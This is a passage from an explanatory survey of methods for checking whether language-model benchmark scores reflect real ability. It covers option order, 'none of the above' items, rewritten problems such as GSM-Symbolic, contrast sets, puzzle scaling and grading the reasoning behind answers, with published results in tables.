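The other 39% were in between. When a model failed to answer correctly in free text, it still picked the right option 56% of the time (19 of 34). That is well above the 25% expected from guessing, and above the 41% that GPT-5.4 scored when given only the questions and options. When a model answered correctly in free text, it picked the wrong option 22% of the time (6 of 27), so multiple-choice options can also hide an ability the model has.

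Multiple-choice results only weakly predicted the quality of the free-text answers. Between a question that a model answered correctly in multiple-choice form and one that it answered incorrectly, the first had the better free-text answer with a probability of 65%, counting ties as half. With no relationship, this would be 50%.

One question asks when the first customer begins to speak in a ten-minute recording. All five models picked the correct time, 08:12, from a list that also contained 06:42, 08:24 and 09:10. In free text, they answered 01:14, 04:55, 05:28, 08:31 and 08:44. Each of these is closer to one of the wrong options than to 08:12, so the models did not pick the option nearest to their own estimate. They may have checked the recording at each listed time, which is easier than finding the moment in the whole recording.

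A question asking for a summary had the opposite result. All five models gave the right answer in free text, but none picked the matching option in the multiple-choice version, and four chose a more dramatic distractor.

Some of the difference between the formats comes from the free-text criteria. Most of the criteria for supporting details (92%) also require the time of an event, which a model choosing an option does not have to provide. The 08:12 question avoids this problem because both formats require a time.

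### When no option is correct

If a model works out the answer before looking at the options, it should notice when that answer is missing. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions, and a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them.

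| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that accuracy should not change if models truly reason, because the medical reasoning stays the same. But the changed questions are harder in one respect, because a solver can no longer just rank four treatments and pick the best. It has to be sure that each of the three listed treatments is wrong before picking "none", and a second-best treatment may seem acceptable.

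The test also can't distinguish poor reasoning from a tendency to avoid "none", because "none" was the right answer to every changed question. A model that never chose it would score zero on those questions, however well it reasoned. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) suggests that this tendency is common. When the correct option was missing from its video questions, six models gave "None of the above" very little probability and were almost as confident in a distractor as they had been in the right answer.

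Raman and colleagues used a better design, in which "none" replaced the correct option in one out of *k* questions and a distractor in the others, so always choosing it or always avoiding it would not work. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose "none" 58% of the time when that was the correct answer and 6% of the time when it was not. Most reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower than on ordinary multiple choice.

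How often models choose "none" also depends on the rest of the item. When reasoning models were given only the options, they chose it 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. Their chains of thought often treated the item as a trick question.

Eltahir and colleagues removed the correct answers to two of the five questions in each group and told the models that a question might have no answer. Seven of eight open-weight models still answered 87% to 100% of the questions whose answer was missing. In ordinary items with a printed "none of these" option, all 11 models answered such questions less often, but ten of them also rejected more questions that did have an answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate of wrongly answering fell from 28% to 12%, while its rate of wrongly rejecting rose from 14% to 27%. A fall in accuracy after such a change should therefore count as evidence of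 pattern matching only if the evaluator reports both kinds of error.

### The order of the options

Rearranging the options leaves the question and the correct answer unchanged. A model that changes its answer must be using the order, at least on that item. An evaluator can ask each question once for every rotation of its options (ABCD, DABC and so on), so that each option appears once in each position. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, split the results into two quantities. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model does not always choose the same answer. The positional skew is the standard deviation of how often each letter gets chosen on those questions. Across all questions, the unevenness of the letters is

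overall unevenness = flip rate × positional skew.

Two models can have the same overall unevenness of 0.02 but different answering patterns. One changes its answer on 40% of questions, with only a mild preference for certain letters (a skew of 0.05). The other changes its answer on only 10% of questions but strongly favours some letters when it does (a skew of 0.20).

Accuracy limits the flip rate, because a model that changes its answer to a question must be wrong at least once. If questions have *k* options and accuracy over all the rotations is *A*, the flip rate can't exceed *k*(1 − *A*). With four options and 95% accuracy, the limit is 20%. Across 41 models or model versions and 12 benchmarks, higher accuracy went with a lower flip rate (a rank correlation of −0.95). Answers changed most often when the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. A high flip rate therefore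 suggests uncertainty more than a particular shortcut. A low flip rate does not prove understanding, because a model can choose the same wrong answer every time.

Reordering the answer options used to change models' accuracy a lot. An early study by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found gaps of roughly 13% to 75%, according to *Bits or permutations?* (2026). Newer models are much less sensitive to order. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that, on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, shuffling the options changed the outcome on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for leading models and 25% to 30% for small ones. Gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so accuracy hardly changed even for the small models. Piercy and colleagues also found that shuffling changed Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.3 points on any of their video benchmarks. Many individual answers could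 still have changed, so an evaluator should also report the flip rate, which is the share of questions whose outcome changes.

Shuffling can't remove clues in the options themselves. In the clinic question, "At 10:30, after one break" stands out wherever it appears. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed three models the answer options for 400 legal questions, but not the questions themselves. It placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. The scores, averaged over the positions, were within 2.2 percentage points of those with the original order.

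### Letters and answer text

Small models often can't follow instructions reliably enough to answer in the required form. Evaluators can instead infer a model's choice from the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations.

Scoring by letter means showing the model the question and options, then checking whether A, B, C or D is the most probable next token. The model must connect each letter with the option beside it. A small model that has not learned this can score at chance even if it has learned the answer, and a bias toward one letter can distort its choices. Ok and colleagues mostly scored by letter and tested two remedies. Dividing each letter's probability by the model's general bias toward that letter reduced the bias but hardly changed the flip rate. Asking each question in two opposite orders and combining the probabilities removed about a third of the flips, though partly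 by making the model give the same wrong answer each time.

To score by answer text, the evaluator shows only the question and computes the probability of each option as its continuation. Letters and positions no longer matter, and the model can't compare the options with each other. But length does matter, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

| Option | Probability of each token | Probability of the whole text | Average per token (geometric mean) |
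|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Four tokens | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |

A two-token option can have a higher total probability than a four-token option but a lower average probability per token, so the scoring rule determines which one counts as the model's answer. Common phrases also have an advantage over unusual ones, whether or not they answer the question. A benchmark can therefore appear to reward different things in a small model depending on the scoring rule.

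When Qwen2.5 7B answered the competition problems, scoring by answer text agreed with the program at only 0.07, compared with 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice. Chandak and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the model cannot write out its reasoning. The result may matter less for short factual questions, where a small model would gain little from writing out steps.

If a model can write a usable answer, the evaluator can read the choice from that answer instead of from letter probabilities. *Bits or permutations?* cites an earlier comparison of cases where the two methods disagreed, in which the order of the options affected written answers less than letter probabilities. But the program that reads the answers has to accept the formats that models use. When Piercy and colleagues ran QBench-Video without the videos, its official scorer gave Gemini 3.6 Flash 17.3%, below the 37.3%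 expected from guessing, because it accepted only a bare letter and 562 of the 868 answers had the letter in parentheses. A more tolerant scorer gave the same answers 50.8%, which showed that the model could answer some of the questions without watching the videos.

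## Changing the question but not what it tests

Besides changing the answer format, an evaluator can rewrite the question. The model's answer should change when the correct answer changes and stay the same otherwise.

We can make both kinds of edit to the clinic question from the first section. If the clinic becomes a repair shop and the patients become customers, the fifth appointment still begins at 10:30. If the doctor takes a break after every second patient instead of every third, the fifth appointment begins at 10:40. A solver that chose option C because it had extra explanation will choose C again after the second edit and get the question wrong.

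| Edit to the clinic question | Correct answer | What an error may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The patients become customers in a repair shop | 10:30, as before | The solver relied on the original wording |
| The doctor takes a break after every second patient | 10:40 | The solver overlooked the change or remembered the old answer |
| Appointments last 15 minutes | 10:10 | The solver remembered the old answer or made an arithmetic slip |

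Edits that keep the correct answer the same can't expose a model that ignores the question, because such a model never changes its answer. An evaluator therefore also needs edits that change the correct answer.

### Scoring a set of variants

Accuracy treats each version of a question as a separate item. Consistency gives credit only if the model gets every version right. For *N* sets of variants it is

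*C* = (number of sets with every version right) / *N*.

Consistency can't exceed average accuracy, so a gap between the two is not in itself a sign of a shortcut. If a model gets each of *m* versions right with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, the expected consistency is *a*^*m*. With 90% accuracy and four versions per set, that is 66%. It would be 90% if all the errors fell in the same sets, and 60% if no two did. A result near 90% therefore suggests that the model can't do some questions in any version, while one near 60% suggests that it gets a single version wrong in questions it can usually do.

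The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered about 97% of single prompts correctly. If their errors were independent, they would answer all four prompts in a family correctly about 89% of the time. The actual average was 85.8%, so independent errors are enough to explain most of the gap.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) made consistency the main score for edits that change the answer. For each of ten datasets, researchers who knew it well, usually because they had created it, edited test items by hand. In one item, the model must say which of two events came first. Changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the order but leaves the rest of the sentence, including any clues in it, unchanged. The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. Most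 edits took one to three minutes. The researchers wrote them without consulting a model, so that the items would not target one model's weaknesses.

These are the results for six of the datasets, each with a strong model of the time:

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
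| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| DROP | Counting and comparing events in a passage | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The consistency figures can be informative within a row, but they are not comparable across rows, because BoolQ has almost five edited versions per question and IMDb has one. Given IMDb's two accuracies, consistency had to be between about 78% and 84%. It was at the bottom of that range, so the model, BERT, almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong. In nearly all of the 22% of pairs it failed, it gave the same label to a review and its opposite.

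The last row tests phrases such as "demanded talks with local US commanders", where "with" belongs to "talks". In "demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Choosing at random between the two words would get both versions right 25% of the time. The parser got both right 17.3% of the time, which suggests that it usually attached "with" to the same word whatever followed.

The edited items might have been harder. To check, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions from each of four datasets, and scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited versions. The four did not include DROP, where models' scores fell most and some edits added reasoning steps. The added steps do not seem to be the main cause of that fall, since the model scored higher on items with added steps (67.5) than on items where the editors had only reordered events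 (47.3).

A low score on contrast sets can reveal that a model follows the wrong rule. A high score proves less, because a model could get the few edits around each item right without following the right rule.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of a task instead of the individual items, and called the resulting variants counterfactual tasks. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, which has no digit 9, the same procedure of adding columns and carrying gives 100. Other variants include a version of the programming language Python that numbers list entries from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start.

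A model might fail such a task because it has not understood the new rule, so the researchers added a simple comprehension check for each task, such as asking which number follows a given number in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks. Across 11 tasks, GPT-4 and three other models of the time mostly did better than guessing under the unfamiliar rules, but consistently worse than under the usual ones. On the addition task, showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

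Unfamiliar rules may also be harder. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 requires an extra digit. They also concede that a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may first recall the tune in its normal key and then shift it, which adds a step. But difficulty can't explain the whole pattern. Base 16 needs more extra digits than base 11, yet all the models did better in it, presumably because programmers use it, so models have seen it more often.

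GPT-4 tended to do better under the new rules on the tasks where it did better under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation lie on a continuum, and that ordinary benchmark scores are still informative about the more general ability.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known rewriting test uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates. One problem describes 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals and 9 are stacking rings, and asks for the number of bouncy balls (14). The template replaces each number with a variable that has a permitted range, and adds conditions to guarantee a sensible answer. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 new problems.

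The researchers also added one or two clauses that require more calculation. In a problem about the price of a phone call, for example, they added a further rate drop after 25 minutes and then a discount on large bills. In a final version, called GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that should not change the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

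| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
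| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Some entries for other models look like copying errors. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version differ by 13 points on the original problems, but have identical averages and spreads in four other columns.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitated steps from their training data. AI has since proved long-open conjectures, and Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem. The remaining question is therefore what we can learn about a test when models' scores drop on altered versions of its questions.

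The two columns with extra clauses are little evidence of pattern matching, because those problems require more steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues considered it significant that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps rose. A fixed chance of error at each step would not produce this pattern, because each added step would then lower accuracy by fewer points than the one before. But they note that a clause does not necessarily add exactly one step, so the second clause may have added more steps than the first.

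### How much of the drop is noise

Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck by how much scores varied among the 50 sets of 100 problems. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* replies that chance alone predicts such variation. If a model solves each problem independently with probability *p*, the number it solves out of *N* has a variance of *Np*(1 − *p*). At 79% accuracy on 100 problems, the standard deviation is about four points. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1% with a published standard deviation of three points. Its scores varied less than if its errors were independent, probably because each set used the same 100 templates.

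The comparison with the original problems is also uncertain. Gemma 2 9B solved 87 of the 100 originals, a score with a standard error of over three points, but Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the 87% as exact in their significance test. They acknowledge that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a grade-school problem should solve every renamed copy of it, so even small variation is a bad sign. That argument supports measuring how consistently a model solves the copies made from each template, and a drop in average accuracy doesn't show this.

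Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models and compared each problem with its own variants. They modelled the probability *P* of a correct answer as

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*V* + *u*ₜ,

where *V* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, and *u*ₜ allows for the difficulty of template *t*. If *β*₁ is zero, rewriting made no difference.

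Rewriting had a statistically significant effect for eight of the 20 models, before correction for the number of tests. That is far fewer than the original paper suggests, but chance alone would produce only about one. The other 12 results don't prove that rewriting had no effect, because with only 100 original answers per model, the analysis could easily miss a drop of a few points.

### When an edit makes the question harder

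An edit can leave the reasoning unchanged and still add irrelevant difficulty, so that the lower score understates the model's ability. GSM-Symbolic adds difficulty by using larger numbers. Its template for the toy problem allows totals from 100 to 500, whereas the original total was 62. The post in ICLR Blogposts estimates from Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy at plain addition that the model would get all three of the problem's calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original ones and 82.1% of the time with the template's. This 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole test. For Llama 3 8B, the difference is less than one point.

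To test this across all the problems, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. The toy problem's 62, 31, 8 and 9 give 5.1, while 300, 80, 50 and 60 give 7.9. When they added this measure to their statistical model, the rewriting effect was no longer significant for four of the eight affected language models. When the language models wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, large numbers no longer had a significant effect.

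Arithmetic errors don't explain every case. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the rewritten problems. For a problem with four calculations, that gap would lower accuracy by about two points, but the model's score fell by eight. Długosz and colleagues likewise found no explanation for Gemma 2 9B and one other model except patterns learned in training. But when they reworded the worked examples in the prompt, the effect disappeared in both models.

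An evaluator can separate the causes of a drop in score by making one change at a time. Suppose a model scores 88% on the original problems, 86% on new ones with equally small numbers and 80% on new ones with larger numbers. If giving the model a calculator raises the last score to 86%, arithmetic errors account for six of the eight points lost. The other two could be due to the model having memorised some of the original problems.

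### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

The drops on GSM-NoOp are too large for noise or arithmetic to explain. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 32 points and o1-preview's by 15. Llama 3 8B's accuracy barely changed when it was shown eight solved variants of the same problem, none with the extra clause.

The LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM Symbolic: Do 2026 Frontier Models Still Fail?* offers another explanation, that a model that subtracts the small kiwis may be making a reasonable guess about an unclear question, since people who add a detail to a maths problem usually mean the solver to use it. Apple had not released Mirzadeh and colleagues' GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 created new versions for the post by adding a clause to each of 945 problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant.

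Across all 945 problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed drops much like those in the original study. On the 117 problems that GPT-5.5 had approved, the drops shrank to between zero and two points, which chance could explain. For example, GPT-5.5 approved a clause saying that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, but rejected one saying that an item was on sale for €12 last month.

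This explanation has a weakness, because the rejected clause gives last month's price, which is irrelevant to what something costs today, and a careful reader would ignore it. By removing the clauses that looked tempting, GPT-5.5 may have removed many of the traps along with the ambiguities. GPT-5.5 approved 12% of the clauses, while Claude Opus, as a second auditor, approved 36%. The two often disagreed, but the drop was close to zero with either selection. It would help to have people solve the rejected problems, since the problem is unclear if most of them also use last month's price, and the models' errors are real if they ignore it.

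In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by generating each problem from a graph of quantities that determines which statements are relevant. Irrelevant statements still affected both the language models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Training with such statements improved performance, so at least part of the weakness came from what the models had been trained on.

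The effect of plain rewording depends heavily on the model. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) rephrased high-school maths problems and tested 34 models. Small models lost 9% to 11%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were comparatively stable. *GSM-Noise*, which gives grade-school problems the kind of clutter found in real requests, also reports that closed models are more robust than open ones such as Llama and Qwen. A rewritten benchmark may therefore reveal a shortcut in a small model without revealing one in a leading model.

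### Defining a concept and applying it

An evaluator can also keep the concept and change the task. A person who can explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables can normally recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that exams for people depend on such regularities. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of those misunderstandings.

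They call such a handful a keystone. Let *f* be an interpretation of a concept, which sorts every possible example into valid or invalid, and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on *S* agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every question in *S* right but differs from *f*\* elsewhere. (The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades meant to look like real settlements.) An exam for people is a valid test of a model if the model can misunderstand the concept only in the ways people do.

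The main experiment covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, with a definition as the keystone. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, write their own and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the error rate on these tasks for concepts that the model had defined correctly:

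| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | About 27% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is easy to misread. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification errors so that guessing between two answers would score 1.

In the experiment, a correct definition from these models poorly predicted whether their other answers were correct. It is less certain that people would do much better, because the paper gives examples of errors it describes as unlike human ones but reports no human error rate. Some tasks also add irrelevant difficulty. A model might have to write an example of a literary device on a given theme, using no adjectives and including the word "gravity". In psychology, the models had to judge whether the writer of an online post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism", and the majority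 view of three experts counted as correct.

A second procedure needs no experts. After a model answers an MMLU question correctly, it writes related questions, answers each one correctly or with a deliberate mistake, and grades those answers in a separate request. Its grades were wrong about 31% of the time, and doubling that gives a potemkin rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because a model may approve its own mistakes, but the procedure also counts careless slips as misunderstanding.

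They also measured incoherence by having models write an example of a concept and later judge whether the example fit the concept. If incoherence and the second potemkin rate both reflect poor understanding, models that are high on one should be high on the other. Across the nine models, the correlation is about −0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the lowest incoherence scores (0.09) and the highest potemkin rate (0.86), while GPT-4o had an incoherence score of 0.64 and a potemkin rate of 0.46. Nine models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a negative correlation is the opposite of the convergent evidence that Cronbach and Meehl looked for.

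### Puzzles that grow

A puzzle can be made larger without changing its rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four such puzzles to avoid the contamination they suspected in maths benchmarks. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The other puzzles involve swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river with limits on who may be together.

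Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 with standard versions of the same models, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The standard models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers saw this as a basic limit on how these models reason.

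*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the test confuses reasoning with typing. The models had to list every move, so a larger puzzle requires a longer answer as well as more planning. The figures below assume ten tokens per move and a solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
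|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 10,000 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | About 41,000 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | About 82,000 | Below 0.1% |

At 13 disks, the list of moves alone would exceed the limit. Well before that, a tiny, constant error rate per move makes performance appear to collapse, though the solver is no worse at any single move than it was with five disks.

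The limit can't directly explain failures on puzzles whose solutions would have fit within it. The comment argues that models have some awareness of how much they can write, so they may stop a long list early. That would explain the shorter reasoning, but so would failing to find the solution.

The comment also warns that automatic scoring can overlook impossible puzzles. In the river puzzle, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that held three people whenever there were more than three pairs. With that boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so a score of zero there is not evidence about the model's ability. This objection does not apply to the other three puzzles.

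Models of that generation do seem to have had a real problem with depth, given their failures on long chain-shaped graphs in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*. The comment recommends checking that every puzzle has a solution and accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that prints the moves. A program shows whether the model knows the method, but not whether it can carry out a thousand steps without a mistake.

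Asking for a single move would also keep the answer short, but it can allow a shortcut. In the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi, which disk moves depends only on how many times the move's number can be divided by 2 without a remainder. Since 500 can be divided twice, move 500 shifts the third-smallest disk, and a solver who knows this rule can name the disk without working through the 499 moves before it.

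## Checking the reasoning behind correct answers

A solver that names the right disk for move 500 may have worked through the puzzle or used the divisibility rule. The answer is the same either way, but the solver's working could show which method it used. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) describes the same problem in students who work out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign. They get the right answer, −3, without understanding how to subtract a negative number. The same method gives −3 for (−8) − 5, where the correct answer is −13. Two types of question accounted for 71% of the study's right answers with wrong reasoning, so the problem depends heavily on the question and its numbers.

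To check the reasoning behind a benchmark score, an evaluator can follow four steps:

1. Ask the model to write out its reasoning, or to state the rule it used, along with its answer.
2. Mark the answer as usual.
3. Have people or another model grade the reasoning without knowing whether the answer was right.
4. Count how many responses fall into each cell of this table:

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
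|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The model probably has the tested ability | A shortcut, a lucky guess or an error that made no difference |
| Wrong answer | A slip at the end, a format problem or a faulty answer key | The model may lack the ability |

Accuracy counts the whole top row, while the share of responses with sound reasoning is the left column. Accuracy therefore overstates the ability if the top right cell is larger than the bottom left, and understates it if the bottom left is larger. (For PRELUDE, Yu and colleagues reported the top left cell as well as accuracy.)

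### Questions meant to join two facts

A multi-hop question is meant to require combining two or more facts. HotpotQA, a set of such questions, pairs each one with the two Wikipedia paragraphs it is based on and eight filler paragraphs. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain Congolese reserve protects. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call them pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, and it includes the former name, so a model could answer correctly without using the paragraph about the reserve.

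Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a version of BERT that read each paragraph separately and kept the answer from the most promising one. It could not combine paragraphs, yet it scored 67 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, while the best models of the time scored about 70. On questions whose two necessary paragraphs are linked by a shared person or thing, graduate students scored 87 with all ten paragraphs and still scored 82 when one of the necessary two was missing.

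Min and colleagues then sorted 100 of these linked questions by hand:

| What the question needs | Share |
|---|---|
| Both facts | 27% |
| One fact, because the filler has no other candidate of the right type | 35% |
| One fact, because the question contains more clues than necessary | 26% |
| One fact, because it asks for only one | 8% |
| Unclear, because the stored answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

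Better filler should fix the second group of questions. When the researchers chose filler that misled their model, its score fell from 67 to 47, then recovered to 60 after retraining with such filler. Some of that recovered score may come from guessing between two or three plausible candidates. The researchers did not measure this, but the model scored near chance on questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first.

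Like other partial-input tests, this one shows only that a shortcut was available.

### Sound steps that miss the answer

Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, graded the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B on HotpotQA and two similar benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They first checked whether the documents settled each question, and discarded 434 of 1,300 questions, including more than half of those from MuSiQue. Each model answered the remaining 866, which gave 2,598 responses.

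In this study, "local" refers to single steps of reasoning and not to the type of question. A response is locally sound if every substantive step follows from the documents or from earlier steps. It is globally sufficient if the reasoning pursues what the question asks and its claims, taken as true, establish the submitted answer. A response that is locally sound but not globally sufficient falls into what Chu and colleagues call the local–global gap. They found 145 such responses, of three kinds:

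- Path deviation (51 responses): the model pursues the wrong target, for example a director's birthplace when the question asks for the birth year.
- Incomplete reasoning (25): the model stops before its steps establish the right answer.
- Answer decoupling (69): the steps establish the right answer, but the model submits a different one. Qwen3-8B worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was born before the director of *Please Give*, then named *Please Give* as the film with the older director.

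Overall, 81.4% of the answers were right, and 73.7% of the responses were both locally sound and globally sufficient, so at least 200 of the 2,114 right answers (9%) came with flawed reasoning. The local–global gap accounts for only 13 of these. Most of the others contained a step that the documents did not support.

The gap is more useful for understanding wrong answers. It includes 132 of the 484 errors, and in cases of answer decoupling, the model reasoned better than its score suggests. Fine-tuning can also widen the gap. When Chu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples of sound reasoning, average accuracy rose, but so did the share of responses in the gap, from 5.4% to more than 10%.

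These are fairly small models, and the Qwen models had their extended thinking mode switched off, so the rates may not apply to leading models. Grading was also difficult. Two people labelled each response, and another person had to settle disagreements on almost a third of them.

### Asking for the rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state a rule instead of grading every step of their reasoning. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as images or as text that used a number for each colour.

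The researchers sorted the stated rules into three groups: intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, and incorrect. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. The colour numbers are arbitrary, and although this rule fits all the examples, it gave the wrong result on the new grid.

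The published percentages can be converted into shares of all 480 puzzles. "Other rule" includes the few rules that were missing or unclear:

| Model and input | Right grid, intended rule | Right grid, other rule | Wrong grid, intended rule | Wrong grid, other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 55% | 21% | 2% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 44% | 17% | 2% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 44% | 11% | 13% | 32% |
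| o3, images | 20% | 9% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5% | 1% | 19% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 4% | 3% | 10% | 83% |

When given the puzzles as text, o3 got 76% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for only 57% of the puzzles, so accuracy overstates how often it found the intended concept. With images, accuracy understates this, because o3 got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, apparently because it often misread the grids. For Claude with text, the two rates are close, because correct grids without the intended rule roughly offset wrong grids with it. Some of Claude's grids were marked wrong only because of their format, and accepting them would raise its accuracy from 55% to 59%.

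People stated the intended rule for 91% of the grids they got right, counting only rules clear enough to classify. When given the grids as text, o3 did so for 73% of the grids it got right. But the people saw images, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given grids of numbers would also use number patterns.

Several rules can fit a few examples, so an unintended rule is not necessarily a bad one. The researchers therefore ran a small follow-up test on ARC-AGI-1, the harder benchmark on which ConceptARC is modelled. When they replaced the numbers with symbols such as "!" and "&", GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The drop suggests that the model relied on the usual numbers, although rows of punctuation may also be harder for it to process.

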